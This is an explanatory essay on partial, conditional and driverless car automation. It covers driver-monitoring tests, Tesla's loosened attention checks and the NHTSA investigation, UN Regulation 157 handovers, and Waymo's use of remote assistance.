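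Tesla wrote in one post that a person might drive half a million miles in 50 years, a distance its fleet covers every 3.5 minutes. It concluded that the system "can react safely to whatever strange scenario you encounter". A large fleet does encounter more odd situations than one driver could, but recording a situation doesn't mean the system will handle it well. The crashes that NHTSA is now investigating happened in conditions that aren't rare, such as glare, fog and dust.

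### How the three systems differ

Super Cruise and BlueCruise allow hands-free driving only on roads that GM and Ford have mapped or approved, mostly motorways. Tesla's system also works on city streets, and the company advertises that it "isn't limited to select highways or specific conditions". All three require the driver to watch the road. The test results in the table come from IIHS's *First partial driving automation safeguard ratings show industry has work to do* (2024).

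| | Tesla Full Self-Driving (Supervised) | GM Super Cruise | Ford BlueCruise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Where it works | City streets and motorways | Mapped roads, mostly motorways | Approved motorways |
| Driver's eyes | On the road | On the road | On the road |
| Driver's hands in the US | May be off the wheel | May be off the wheel | May be off the wheel |
| Changes lanes with no input from the driver (2024) | Yes | Yes | No |
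| Reminds an inattentive driver early enough (2024) | Almost | Yes | Yes |
| Emergency procedures, out of three (2024) | One or two | Three | One or two |
| Overall safeguard rating (2024) | Poor | Marginal | Poor |

The ratings apply to one model from each maker, and the Tesla's software predated a December 2023 recall. The kind of attention a system needs also depends on where it operates. A mapped motorway has no crossing pedestrians, but it gives the driver long stretches with nothing to do. City streets keep the driver more alert but may leave only a second or two to correct a mistake.

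### How a car checks on its driver

A driver monitoring system uses sensors and software to judge from gaze, head position or hands on the wheel whether the driver is attentive. A typical sequence goes like this:

1. A sensor in the steering column measures torque, the small twisting force of hands resting on the wheel. Some cars have a touch-sensitive rim instead.
2. A camera facing the driver locates the face and estimates where the head is pointing and, in better systems, where the eyes are looking.
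3. Software starts a timer when the eyes leave the road, or when the hands leave the wheel in a car that requires them there.
4. When the timer reaches a limit, the car displays a warning, then adds a sound, a vibration, a tug on the seat belt or a short pulse of the brakes.
5. If the driver still doesn't respond, the car slows down. It may also call for help and lock the driver out of the automation for the rest of the trip.

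Torque sensing is easy to fool, because a weight hanging from the wheel can register as a hand. It also can't show where the driver is looking. The IIHS test protocol, *Safeguards For Partial Driving Automation* (2024), therefore includes an attempt to fool the system with an ankle weight on the steering wheel. In other tests, engineers cover the camera with foil or drape cheesecloth over the driver's face. The driver also looks down at the centre of the wheel, first with the eyes alone and then with the whole head. A system that tracked only the head would miss a driver who faces forward while reading a phone in her lap.

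To test the timers, the driver looks down and holds a smartphone-sized foam block in both hands. For the top mark, the car must give two kinds of alert together within 10 seconds, then add a third kind or start slowing within 20. In any case, it must start slowing within 35 seconds, call for help, and keep the automation locked until the driver restarts the car. The lockout must wait until the driver has taken control, because a car that stopped steering for an unconscious driver would put the driver in more danger.

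The Teammate system in the Lexus LS gave visible and audible alerts after 4 seconds and began an emergency slowdown after 16. At motorway speed, about 30 metres a second, a car would travel 120 metres before the alerts and 480 metres before it began to slow. One Nissan system gave its first alerts after about 6 seconds and pulsed the brakes after about 21. Seven of the 14 systems gave no double alert in the first 15 seconds, or 450 metres.

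IIHS rated only one of the 14 systems, Teammate, acceptable. It rated two marginal and 11 poor. A poor rating doesn't always mean that a system checks attention badly, because IIHS adds up penalty points across its tests and rates a system poor if it gets 50 or more. BlueCruise was rated poor even though it met every requirement for reminders and nearly every one for monitoring. A large share of its points must therefore have come from the tests of seat belts and other safety features, which check, for example, whether an unbelted driver can switch the system on.

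### What gaze does not show

These checks all concern the driver's body, so a driver who faces the road with her hands ready would pass them even while rehearsing an argument with her boss. Software might try to infer a wandering mind from how little the eyes move, but a calm, attentive driver on an empty road may look much the same.

A timer can miss a lot even as a measure of gaze. Suppose it allows four seconds of looking away and resets whenever the driver looks back at the road. A driver who repeatedly reads for three seconds and glances up for one will never trigger an alert, although her eyes are off the road three-quarters of the time. Designers can instead add up the time spent looking away, but a stricter limit will also annoy drivers who are checking mirrors or looking for an exit.

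The IIHS tests also take place in daylight and good weather on straight roads, and drivers aren't allowed to wear sunglasses in tests that involve eye tracking. As Automotive Fleet explains, the ratings leave out how well the cameras and radar identify obstacles. So they don't show how often an attentive driver would have to step in.

### How Tesla has changed its checks

Tesla has mostly loosened its checks in the United States. In 2023 its chief executive, Elon Musk, said the company would gradually reduce the reminders to apply force to the wheel as safety improved. In 2024 Tesla switched to monitoring drivers with the cabin camera, and US drivers have since been free to keep their hands off the wheel at any speed, according to UA.News' *Dutch regulator approves stricter Tesla driver monitoring*, which relays a report by the electric-car site Electrek.

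At a shareholder meeting in November 2025, Musk said that Tesla would effectively allow drivers to text within a month or two. A month later, an owner asked whether he could text while using version 14.2.1. Musk replied, "Depending on context of surrounding traffic, yes". Texting while driving is illegal in 49 states, and it remains illegal even if a software update stops the car from warning drivers who do it.

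Version 14.3.3, in May 2026, reduced the reminders again. Teslarati's *Tesla scales back driver monitoring with latest Full Self-Driving release* presents this as progress but warns that the system does not perform well enough for owners to stop paying attention. According to the version 15 release notes, reproduced in Teslarati's *Tesla Full Self-Driving v15 rollout begins* (2026), the camera can now monitor more drivers who wear hats or sunglasses, but Tesla has made the monitoring less strict in "higher speed driver profiles", the settings for people who want the car to drive faster. That seems backwards, since a faster car covers more road during a two-second glance.

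In the same month, November 2026, the Dutch vehicle authority, RDW, approved an update that made Tesla's European checks stricter. It warns drivers earlier, requires hands on the wheel above 130 kilometres an hour, and counts distraction during a manoeuvre as a full violation. So Tesla can evidently build stricter checks and chooses to use looser ones in America.

Musk's publicity weakens the instruction to watch the road. Lambert (2026) reports in *Musk promotes blatant Tesla FSD misuse as crash lawyers rejoice* that in September 2026 Musk shared a video of a 98-year-old who admits that he doesn't watch the road. In *Elon Musk says Tesla self-driving makes seniors safer*, Osmonbekov (2026) contrasts a Tesla advertisement featuring a 93-year-old with the fine print, which requires an attentive driver. She argues that the people who need the system most may be the least able to supervise it.

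A US congressman has asked NHTSA whether Tesla's driver monitoring works at all, after footage emerged of 43 Tesla drivers asleep at the wheel (Popa, 2026, *Lawmaker demands federal action after 43 Tesla drivers were filmed asleep*). We can't estimate how often drivers fall asleep from 43 cases in a fleet of millions, but closed eyes should be among the easiest things for a camera to detect.

### NHTSA's investigation of late warnings

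NHTSA is investigating whether Tesla's system warns drivers in time when its cameras cannot see well. The agency opened the inquiry in October 2024 after four crash reports and upgraded it to an "engineering analysis" on 18 March 2026. According to Land Line's *Tesla ‘self-driving’ feature under scrutiny as feds ramp up investigation*, the upgrade means the agency has found enough to suggest a significant problem. It may still close the case without finding a defect, or it may force a recall.

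NHTSA opened this stage with *FSD Collisions in Reduced Roadway Visibility Conditions* (2026), which covers about 3.2 million vehicles and nine crashes, one of them fatal. NHTSA will also analyse six more recent incidents. In mid-2021 Tesla began to drop radar and rely on cameras alone, and it added software to detect when glare, fog or dust had degraded the cameras' view. In the crashes NHTSA reviewed, this software failed to recognise the conditions or gave no alert until immediately before impact. Tesla's responses revealed more crashes of this kind, in which the system also lost track of the vehicle ahead or never detected it.

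Tesla started work on an improved version in June 2024, the day after it reported the fatal crash, which had happened seven months earlier. Tesla concluded that the improvement might have affected three of the nine crashes. NHTSA thinks gaps in Tesla's data may have led the company to report too few crashes. When NHTSA closed the earlier stage of its investigation, it noted Tesla's April 2025 claim that a new way of processing camera signals eliminates the problem with glare. The agency did not know when Tesla had deployed this method or in which cars.

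Tesla could answer that a Level 2 driver is formally required to watch the road whether or not the car gives a warning, and that anyone can see fog. But she can see the fog without knowing that it has blocked the cameras' view, and with the sun visor down, she may see well in glare that blinds them. As long as the car keeps to its lane as smoothly as before, she has no sign that she is now the only one watching. NHTSA's July letter suggests that the drivers may not have known that conditions had impaired the system, or that they were responsible for stepping in.

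In the letter, NHTSA also asks why Tesla changed its "FSD Degraded" alert from red to yellow and removed the chime in 2024. It wants an explanation of 15 public statements, including Musk's reply about texting and a video he shared in which a driver makes espresso, leans the seat back until the wheel is out of reach and talks of taking a nap. It asks which activities Tesla considers acceptable at the wheel, and for any studies of how fast people react while doing them. Tesla had until 12 August 2026 to respond. Land Line found that nearly all of the 55 documents then on the investigation's public page were redacted or contained Tesla's requests for redaction, so the public may not learn much from Tesla's answers.

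Nine crashes are too few to show how often the system fails in poor visibility, but they can show a design fault if the same late warning recurs. Electrek's *Tesla is one step away from having to recall FSD* describes this investigation as NHTSA's third concurrent one into Full Self-Driving. The agency had opened another in October 2025, after reports that cars using the system ran red lights and entered opposing lanes.

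The system isn't necessarily to blame for a crash that involves it. Campbell (2026), in *NTSB investigators confirm Tesla driver overrode Full Self-Driving system in fatal crash*, reported that federal crash investigators found the driver had overridden the system in one fatal case, which NHTSA is also examining.

### Rules in the United States, Europe and China

No US federal standard limits how long the driver of a Level 2 car may look away before the car must react. Carmakers certify their own vehicles, and NHTSA steps in afterwards if it suspects a defect. This lets companies change their software quickly, whether to improve it or to loosen an attention check.

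In Europe, an authority must approve a partial automation system before anyone can use it. UN Regulation 171, in force since 2024, requires cars with these systems to monitor the driver, escalate warnings and then stop if the driver doesn't respond. RDW, the Dutch vehicle authority, approved Tesla's system in April 2026. It tested the November update on its own track and on public roads before approving that too. At least twelve EU countries now allow Tesla's system. EU-wide approval needs the votes of 15 member states with 65% of the EU's population.

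Approval in advance doesn't guarantee openness. According to Popa, Tesla asked for the safety file behind its European approval to stay confidential. Lambert (2026), in *Tesla drops 'Full Self-Driving' name in Europe after Germany pushback*, reported that the company now calls the product Tesla Assisted Driving in Europe, after Germany called the old name misleading.

China has moved closer to the European approach. After a fatal crash in March 2025 involving a Xiaomi car with driver assistance, the industry ministry told carmakers to stop advertising such systems as autonomous driving and to get approval before updating them remotely. That September it proposed a mandatory safety standard for Level 2 systems, including driver-monitoring requirements. Musk was still hoping for Chinese approval in December 2026. *Tesla FSD v15 starts rolling out in US* (2026), a report from a Malaysian motoring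 site, lists China as a market, though this probably refers to a more limited version.

### Does the design create the inattention it forbids?

Critics object that partial automation takes away what keeps a driver attentive but still requires her to pay attention. Each uneventful trip gives her another reason to think watching is unnecessary. Better software makes this problem worse because the driver sees fewer mistakes and gets less practice at catching them.

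In response, Tesla reports one major collision per 6 million miles with the system on. That is nine times the distance it gives for the average US driver, but only about three times the distance for Teslas driven manually with active safety features on. Nobody has independently audited these figures, and IIHS has found little evidence that partial automation in general prevents crashes. Musk has used the company's safety data to justify relaxing the attention checks.

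This reasoning is flawed even if the figures are right, because the record reflects the software and the watching driver together. It can't show what would happen if the driver watched less. Suppose the software makes a dangerous mistake every 10,000 miles and the driver catches 99 in 100. The car then crashes once in a million miles. If looser checks lead her to catch only 95 in 100, it crashes once in 200,000 miles, five times as often with the same software.

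Tesla would say that its software is improving. It claims that version 15 improved the rate of "critical interventions" 25-fold, though it hasn't defined the term or said what it is comparing. If the hypothetical mistakes also became 25 times rarer, one would occur every 250,000 miles, and a driver who caught 95 in 100 would crash once every 5 million miles. But if she got so used to good driving that she caught only half, she would crash once every 500,000 miles, twice as often as at the start. So better software can justify looser checks only if it improves faster than the driver's attention declines, and Tesla would need to measure both.

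The makers have a better argument about drivers who will text whatever the car does. Teslarati argues that frequent reminders frustrate drivers into switching the system off. A driver who then texts while steering by hand is probably in more danger than if the car had kept driving without reminding her. Looser checks may help her, but they also remove a deterrent for drivers who would otherwise have left the phone alone. The net effect depends on how many drivers of each kind there are.

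## Let the driver look away until the car asks for help

Drivers who supervise automation tend to neglect their duty to watch the road. Conditional automation (Level 3) removes that duty until the car issues a takeover request. Carmakers have sold such systems since 2021, but both German companies that offered them withdrew them in 2026, while General Motors was preparing its own.

### The case for letting people look away

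The main attraction is free time. In its press release *Level 3 highly automated driving available in the new BMW 7 Series* (2023), BMW Group promised that drivers could turn to "other in-vehicle activities" at up to 60 kilometres an hour, even in the dark. Honda had already let drivers of its Legend saloon watch television on the car's screen in Japanese traffic jams, and Mercedes-Benz sold its Drive Pilot system on a similar promise. Tyson Becker, who directs autonomous vehicle strategy at GM, suggests in KSAT's *From ‘hands-free’ to ‘eyes-off’* (2026) that people will use their laptops, take meetings or watch movies.

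In the same report, market analyst Sam Abuelsamid says this is the point where customers become more willing to pay, because the car is "potentially giving the driver back some time". That fits the earlier estimate that a commuter gains no free time below Level 3.

Level 3 also makes it clearer who is driving. *Automated Lane Keeping Systems (ALKS) and Listing of Self-Driving Vehicles*, from Britain's Vehicle Certification Agency, describes the system as performing the driving task "instead of the driver". The person doesn't have to guess whether the software has noticed a hazard. If glare or fog impairs the cameras, as in the Tesla crashes that NHTSA is investigating, a Level 3 car has to detect the problem itself and ask the driver to take over. If it doesn't, a driver who was reading hasn't neglected anything, though how courts would divide the blame is a separate question.

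### Who sells it, and who has stopped

Mercedes paused Drive Pilot in January 2026, and the updated S-Class arrived without it, according to electrive's *Mercedes pauses Level 3 driving assistance* (2026). American buyers thereby lost their only eyes-off system, as Dnistran reports in *The Only 'Eyes-Off' Driving System For Personal Cars In America Is Dead*. BMW then dropped its own system, Personal Pilot L3, from the 7 Series it updated in the spring. The two systems had been the only ones on offer in Germany, according to heise's *Autonomous Driving*, so private buyers in either country now seem unable to order a new car with Level 3.

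| System | Where and when it works | Status in late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Honda Legend | Traffic jams in Japan | On sale from 2021, since discontinued |
| Mercedes-Benz Drive Pilot | Certain motorways, up to 95 km/h in Germany and about 64 km/h in the US | Paused |
| BMW Personal Pilot L3 | German motorways, up to 60 km/h, day or night | Dropped |
| GM's next Super Cruise | Motorways | Planned for 2028 |

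Drive Pilot's limits explain much of Mercedes's retreat. The American version worked only at traffic-jam speeds, on some motorways in California and Nevada. Particle.news' *Mercedes Pauses Drive Pilot Level 3, Drops ‘Eyes‑Off’ From Upcoming S‑Class Refresh*, a digest of press coverage, adds that drivers could not switch it on at night or in rain. Mercedes tried to widen its use with a software update, described in a notice to dealers from Mercedes-Benz USA (2025), that made it available in more situations, including some construction zones. Seven months later the company paused Drive Pilot. TechSpot's *Mercedes is hitting pause on Level 3 hands-off driving, for now* attributes the decision to rising costs, limited usability and changes among suppliers.

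BMW gave a similar explanation. It said demand "was not at a stage where we could be profitable" (BMWBlog). The option cost €6,000 in Germany, while the Level 2 system on the newer iX3 costs €1,450 (BMWBlog). For the commuter who spends ten minutes a day in traffic jams, the freed time was worth about $170 a year. If we treat a euro as a dollar, the option would take 35 years to pay for itself. A system that covered all her motorway driving, worth about $700 a year, would pay for itself in under nine years.

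This may be why the next group of makers is aiming for motorway speeds. GM will start with the 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ, an expensive electric SUV, and then move to its large petrol SUVs and pickups (Walford, 2026, *Autonomous Hands-Off Driving Coming to GM 1st to 2028 Cadillac Escalade IQ*). It has given no date for the wider rollout. Volkswagen's Chinese arm has a permit to test Level 3 cars in Hefei and hopes to deliver them in 2027 (Lambert, 2026, *Volkswagen gets L3 autonomous driving test permit in China, eyes 2027*). But Stellantis, the owner of Jeep and Peugeot, shelved its Level 3 programme in 2025 (S&P Global, 2026).

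Mercedes has changed its mind more than once. It told WardsAuto it would develop a later Level 3 system for speeds up to 81 miles an hour (130 kilometres an hour). Perez reports in *Mercedes Was 'Too Early' On Hands-Free Driving* that by November 2026 the company's technology chief, Jörg Burzer, was saying Mercedes had been "too early" and would skip Level 3 altogether. Burzer doesn't expect a Level 4 Mercedes to be on sale until after 2030.

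In the meantime, Mercedes is going back to systems that drivers must supervise. DeMattia's *Mercedes Is Bringing Hands-Free Driving To Certain U.S. Highways In 2027* describes a Level 2 system that works at up to 85 miles an hour, about twice the limit of Drive Pilot in America. It helps customers on far more of their journeys, but it doesn't free up their time because they have to keep watching the road.

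### One handover, step by step

*UN Regulation No. 157* (2023) has the most detailed rules for a handover. It has been in force since January 2021 and has 57 parties, not including the United States. It covers cars that keep themselves in their lane on roads that exclude pedestrians and cyclists and have a physical barrier between the two directions of traffic. The original version capped the speed at 60 kilometres an hour. The current amendments, in force since January 2023, raise the cap to 130 for cars that can change lanes by themselves on the way to an emergency stop.

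The timing of the handover appears to be unchanged since then. GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2022), an entry in a database of vehicle rules, summarises four later supplements, and none of the summaries mentions the timing. A fifth supplement, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* (2026), would exempt systems that an authority has approved under a broader UN regulation on automated driving.

That broader regulation, number 185, is not yet in force. UN News (2026) expected it to take effect about a month after its adoption in June, but the formal notice from the United Nations (2026) gives countries six months from 30 July to object. The regulation therefore cannot take effect before the end of January 2027.

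Under Regulation 157, a handover goes like this:

1. **Trigger.** The car recognises that it will not be able to continue. The driver's exit may be coming up, the lane markings may have disappeared, or a sensor may have failed.
2. **Takeover request.** The regulation calls this a "transition demand". The car shows a visual signal and adds a sound, a vibration or both. It also shuts off any film or game on its own screens. It keeps driving, and may slow down, but it normally may not stop yet.
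3. **Escalation.** Within 4 seconds of the first signal, the car must make the warning stronger and include one that the driver can feel.
4. **Response.** The driver takes hold of the wheel. If the car confirms that she is attentive, the system switches off and she is driving. She can also end it by steering, or by braking or accelerating while holding the wheel.
5. **Minimum risk manoeuvre.** If she does not respond, the car begins to bring itself to a stop, normally no sooner than 10 seconds after the request began. It switches on the hazard lights and aims to brake no harder than 4 metres a second every second. It must choose the safest stopping place it can reach, which may be the hard shoulder or its own lane.
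6. **Standstill.** The system switches off and leaves the hazard lights on. The driver can't use it again until she has restarted the car.

The table converts these times into distances, assuming the car holds its speed until it starts braking, then slows by 4 metres per second each second.

| | At 60 km/h | At 130 km/h |
|---|---|---|
| First signal to escalation (4 seconds) | 67 m | 144 m |
| First signal to start of the manoeuvre (10 seconds) | 167 m | 361 m |
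| Braking to a standstill | 35 m | 163 m |
| Whole distance from first signal to standstill | about 200 m | about 520 m |

After asking for help, the car must give the driver at least ten seconds to respond, and its designer may allow more. Experiments are needed to determine whether ten seconds is enough for a person to work out what is happening, because setting a regulatory minimum doesn't establish that.

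The attention check in the fourth step is fairly weak. The car may accept eyes mainly on the road, eyes on the mirrors, or a head turned mainly towards the driving task. A driver could pass within a second of looking up from a novel, before she understands why she needs to take over.

The regulation is stricter about separating the driver's role from the car's. When the system switches off, the car may not automatically switch to lane centring or adaptive cruise control, so the driver can't assume that something is still steering for her. She gets the whole task back, apart from emergency braking and some corrective steering that may fade out gradually. If she only touches the brake pedal with her hands off the wheel, the system stays on and issues a takeover request. These rules prevent moments when neither the driver nor the car is driving, but they also mean that a person who was reading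 a moment ago must take over steering, controlling speed and watching the road all at once.

### Planned and unplanned handovers

The regulation calls a motorway exit a planned event because it is known in advance from the route. The takeover request must come early enough for the car to stop before the event if the driver doesn't respond. At 130 kilometres an hour, that means at least 520 metres before the point where the system has to end. Most makers would presumably give much more notice, to avoid cars stopping on the motorway over a missed exit.

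Unplanned events include roadworks, bad weather, missing lane markings and cargo that falls from a lorry. The car has to issue a takeover request as soon as it detects one of these, which may give the driver far less than ten seconds' notice. If a crate lands on the road 100 metres ahead of a car travelling at 130 km/h, the car will reach it in 2.8 seconds. To stop in time, the car must immediately brake at about 6.5 m/s², which the regulation classes as an emergency manoeuvre. It has to do this without the driver, though a takeover request may follow.

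So during the ten seconds, the car must often cope with a problem that has already begun. The regulation requires it to be able to stop behind a stationary vehicle from any speed at which it operates, so its sensors must detect the vehicle from at least the car's stopping distance. To give the driver ten seconds' notice and then stop gently, the car would need to recognise the vehicle from more than half a kilometre away, which is probably beyond the reliable range of most cars' sensors. For roadworks or a closed lane, designers can use detailed, up-to-date maps and live traffic reports to give earlier warning.

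Rain and fog usually build up more gradually. The car can slow down as visibility drops, and slowing from 130 to 60 kilometres an hour cuts the distance it needs from about 520 metres to 200. This helps explain why the first Level 3 systems worked only in slow traffic. At 60, a car can see most of the road it will cover before the person has to act.

To handle faults, the car needs spare equipment more than foresight. If one camera fails, the car must issue a takeover request immediately and keep driving, so it needs other sensors that can replace enough of the camera's function. The regulation makes an exception for severe failures, such as the loss of an essential control unit or a sudden loss of tyre pressure. In those cases the car may start the minimum risk manoeuvre at once, so the driver may get no notice.

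### Why the person must stay awake and in the seat

A Level 3 car doesn't need the driver to watch the road, but it still monitors them to check that they can take over. A driver who is watching a film can hear an alarm, look up and take the wheel. One who is asleep has to wake up first and may stay groggy for a while, and one who has climbed into the back seat can't reach the controls.

If the driver leaves the seat for more than a second or unfastens the belt, the car must issue a takeover request. It must also have detected at least two signs in the last 30 seconds that she is available, such as blinking, deliberate movement or use of a control. If it hasn't, it gives a distinctive warning and, unless she responds, issues a takeover request within 15 seconds.

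A driver who falls asleep at 130 kilometres an hour could travel about two kilometres before the car begins its emergency stop. This assumes the car treats her as awake for 30 seconds after her last signs of wakefulness, warns her for 15 seconds, and then asks her to take over for 10, a total of 55 seconds. The car is still monitoring the road, so the delay matters only if the car meets something it can't handle.

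Unlike the Level 2 checks, these checks have to allow for a driver who reads for an hour. That makes it harder to detect dozing with a camera, because someone reading quietly, with lowered eyelids and a still head, can look much like someone asleep.

How quickly the driver can take over also depends on what she is doing. The rule on shutting off entertainment applies to the car's own displays, but not to a paperback or, unless the maker finds a way to link it, a phone. A film on the dashboard will stop when the takeover request begins, but a driver in the middle of a text message may try to finish it. GM's promise of laptops and meetings is therefore more demanding than Honda's offer of television, since the driver also has to put the laptop down before she can take the wheel.

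### Does the car still need the person?

If a car can avoid a fallen crate, drive on with a failed camera and stop safely when nobody responds, it is hard to see why it needs a person to take over. A designer who has built all this has done much of the work of Level 4, but the customer still has to stay awake. electrive's *Following Mercedes, BMW also abandons Level 3 automated driving* (2026) describes Level 3 as commercially difficult because the technology is expensive and drivers can use it in only a few situations.

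Defenders of Level 3 can reply that having a person to take over lets the system be used in more places. The system doesn't have to handle roadworks or a police officer's hand signals. It only has to detect that it can't and keep the car safe until someone takes over, which is an easier problem. The person also makes emergency stops rarer, which matters because the regulation lets a car stop in its own lane if it can't reach anywhere better. A car stopped in the middle lane of a motorway is a serious hazard, even with its lights flashing.

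Invented numbers can illustrate how much the driver might contribute. Suppose 100,000 cars each cover 10,000 kilometres a year with the system on, and each meets a situation it can't handle once every 200 kilometres. The cars would make 5 million emergency stops a year if nobody took over, and 50,000 if drivers took over 99 times in 100. No road authority would accept 5 million stops, and 50,000 might still cause trouble.

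The reply is weaker if the car can reliably find a safe place to stop. A Level 4 system for motorways could also let its owner drive through the roadworks or take the exit, and if she was asleep, it could wait in a service area. She would still extend the system's usefulness, as she does at Level 3, but nobody's safety would depend on her answering within seconds. The designer would have to add Level 4's guarantee of a safe stop, which must hold even on miles of motorway under repair with no shoulder. That is a large addition, so a maker who can't yet provide it has a reason to sell Level 3 first. According to *The UN GTR for ADS*, by the vehicle-security company AUTOCRYPT, the new UN regulation covers both, with one category for systems that need a fallback user and another for systems that do not.

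## Take the driver's role away altogether

In driverless operation (Level 4), the person in the car does not even have to stay awake to answer a takeover request. Waymo, the largest operator of driverless taxis in the United States, chose this approach after testing supervised driving with Google employees.

### Google's commuter test

Waymo began as Google's self-driving project. Its *Why we're aiming for fully self-driving vehicles* (2015) describes a trial that started in autumn 2012, when the engineers thought their software was good enough for people outside the team to try. The volunteers, all Google employees, used the project's Lexus cars on the motorway part of their commute. They drove onto the motorway by hand, settled into a single lane and then switched the system on. Google told them the technology was at an early stage and that they must pay attention the whole time, ready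 to take over at any moment. They signed forms promising to do so, and they knew they would be on camera.

All the volunteers said the system made the commute less stressful and tiring. One woman had the energy to exercise and cook dinner for her family afterward. A man who loved driving his sports car had scoffed at the idea, but enjoyed handing over the tedious part. This supports the carmakers' claim that automation makes driving less tiring, though the volunteers may have felt rested partly because they weren't supervising the system much.

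Google found that the people testing its self-driving cars weren't paying attention as they had promised. While the car was travelling at 65 miles an hour, one turned round and searched the back seat for his laptop so he could charge his phone. The company concluded that people trust a technology very quickly once they see it work, and then find it hard to "dip in and out" of driving.

Google considered features that would keep drivers engaged enough to take over. It also cited one study in which drivers needed five to eight seconds to regain control safely after a handover, and another in which they took up to 17 seconds to respond. At 65 miles an hour, a car covers almost 500 metres in 17 seconds. The company doubted that a person who had just taken the wheel would understand the traffic well enough to act correctly. It therefore dropped the handover and set out to build cars that drive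 from door to door without human intervention. It also wanted to serve people who can't drive.

### Does the argument hold?

Google's reasoning depends on four premises:

1. People who supervise a car that drives well soon stop paying attention, even after promising to watch.
2. A person who isn't paying attention can't take over safely in the time available.
3. Keeping people attentive is about as hard as building a car that doesn't need them.
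4. Engineers can build a car that, within set limits, copes with whatever it meets or stops safely.

If all four are true, a designer should stop relying on the driver and spend the effort on the machine.

The test supports the first premise but can't show how common the problem is, because Google doesn't say how many people took part or how often they looked away. The volunteers were employees who had signed a promise and were on camera, so they were probably more careful than ordinary owners would be. On the other hand, Google doesn't mention an alarm for volunteers who looked away, and most cars with partial automation now have one. Research on vigilance tests this premise better than Google's anecdotes do.

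The second premise is strong for Level 2, where the driver may get no warning at all. It is weaker for Level 3, where UN Regulation 157 normally gives the driver at least ten seconds to take over. That is enough for someone who needs eight seconds but not for someone who needs 17, and the car stops by itself if the driver is too slow.

Google was guessing when it gave the third premise, that holding people's attention was "probably just as hard" as full automation. Cameras that track a driver's gaze have since improved, but Tesla's looser checks in America show that a company may not use them fully.

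The fourth premise was a forecast in 2015, and it now has the most evidence behind it. Waymo was giving more than 400,000 paid rides a week by February 2026. *Are robotaxis finally here?* (Domonoske, 2026) reports that IIHS found Waymo's cars crash 68% less often per mile than human drivers, though that comparison needs careful handling. But these cars also get help from people outside them. In *Waymo Tap-Dances about Overseas Remote Drivers* (2026), Philip Koopman, a specialist in the safety of self-driving cars, argues that the safety of the car and its remote assistant should be judged together. Waymo's record therefore shows what a car can do with people on call, which is a weaker claim than "no human intervention".

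### What takes over from the driver

When something breaks in an ordinary car, the driver is the backup. She can often steer to the side of the road even if the power steering fails. A driverless car needs backup equipment, limits on where it goes and a way to stop safely on its own.

Seven American companies described some of these arrangements in early 2026, in letters to Edward Markey, a US senator who was investigating their remote staff. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) explains that if nobody answers a request from one of Aurora's driverless trucks, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway. Waymo says in its letter that its cars have redundant computers, sensors and software.

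Spare parts help because a part and its spare rarely fail at the same moment. Suppose, for illustration, that each of a car's two computers fails once in 10,000 hours of driving, and the car needs one minute to reach a safe place after the first failure. One of them will fail every 5,000 hours on average. The chance that the other fails during the next minute is 1 in 600,000, so the car will lose both about once in 3 billion hours. This calculation assumes that the failures are independent, but a software bug shared by all the computers could disable them together, however many spares the car had.

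The operational design domain can shrink as well as grow. Stillman reports in *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* that Waymo recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 and suspended freeway driving after its cars drove through construction zones at speed. The company might have asked a human driver to handle the construction zones, but with none on board, it had to stay off freeways entirely until it had fixed the problem.

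A Level 4 car must be able to reach a minimal risk condition without help, whatever goes wrong. Waymo says a car that loses contact with its remote staff can keep driving until it finds an appropriate place to pull over. Motional's cars move to a safe position or stay in one, and come to a controlled stop that suits the road.

It is less clear how safe such a stop has to be. Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor who studies automated driving, has spent four years asking for the SAE standard to set a minimum. In *On Waymo's Traffic Jams*, he argues that a car belongs at Level 4 if it keeps moving safely or reaches a minimal risk condition while it waits for remote advice. If it simply pauses in a live lane, in a way a human driver would not, he thinks Level 3 is arguably the better label. This seems right, because a car that can't get out of traffic without an answer still relies on a person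 as its fallback, even though that person is in an office. Smith adds that the standard may soon replace "minimal risk condition" with "mitigated risk condition", which sounds weaker.

### How a car asks for help

Remote assistance is advice given to a driverless car by a person elsewhere, while the car keeps control of its own steering and brakes. The letters to Markey describe a process that works roughly like this:

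1. The car meets something ambiguous, such as a blocked pickup area. It continues if it can, or slows down or stops.
2. It sends a request, which may be a question or a plan for the person to approve. Waymo matches each request with a free agent who has the right certification.
3. The agent looks at the scene through the car's cameras and sensors, then answers the question, approves the plan or suggests another path.
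4. The car checks the advice against what is around it at that moment, and follows, delays or rejects it. Waymo gives the example of a car that put off taking a suggested path because a cyclist was about to enter it.
5. The agent returns to the pool and takes the next request, probably from a different car.

Waymo says its remote agents answer the average request in "a matter of seconds", and that its cars resolve the vast majority of requests themselves before the agent replies. The agents' tasks range from checking whether a car is clean to suggesting a way round an obstacle. A separate team, based entirely in the United States, deals with collisions, the police and towing. If Motional's staff can't solve a problem remotely, the company may send someone to the car.

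Unlike drivers supervising a Level 2 car, Waymo's agents don't watch a car for hours in case it makes a mistake, so they largely avoid the problem of staying vigilant. But they begin each request with no situation awareness and have to build it from a screen within seconds. This is similar to a Level 3 handover, although less dangerous because the car is usually stationary or moving slowly and the automation stays in control.

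The arrangement also depends on the car detecting when it needs help. If its software misinterprets the road but registers no uncertainty, the car won't send a request, and nobody will be watching to correct it. The cars that drove through construction zones may have made this kind of mistake.

Remote staff can also get tired. Aurora's remote staff work 12-hour shifts. May Mobility, which runs driverless shuttles, gives its staff a ten-minute break for every 75 minutes worked. Both companies train their staff to manage fatigue or check them for it, but no federal standard limits how long remote staff can work.

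### When a person drives from a distance

In remote driving, a person elsewhere directly controls the car's steering and speed. It looks similar from the passenger's seat, but the car depends much more on the network.

| | Remote assistance | Remote driving |
|---|---|---|
| Who steers and brakes? | The car | The person elsewhere |
| What does the person send? | Answers, approvals and suggested paths | Steering and speed commands |
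| What if the picture is late? | The advice may be out of date, so the car must check it | The person steers for a position the car has already left |
| Who uses it? | All seven companies | Tesla, as a last resort |

Markey's office cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous. In that time a car travels about 1.3 metres at 10 miles an hour and almost 9 metres at 65, so low speed is the main protection.

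Tesla lets its remote staff take direct control of a car only after they have tried everything else, and only when it is moving at 2 miles an hour or less. They can then drive it at up to 10 miles an hour. The company says this lets them get a car out of a bad position without waiting for a firefighter or a Tesla employee to reach it.

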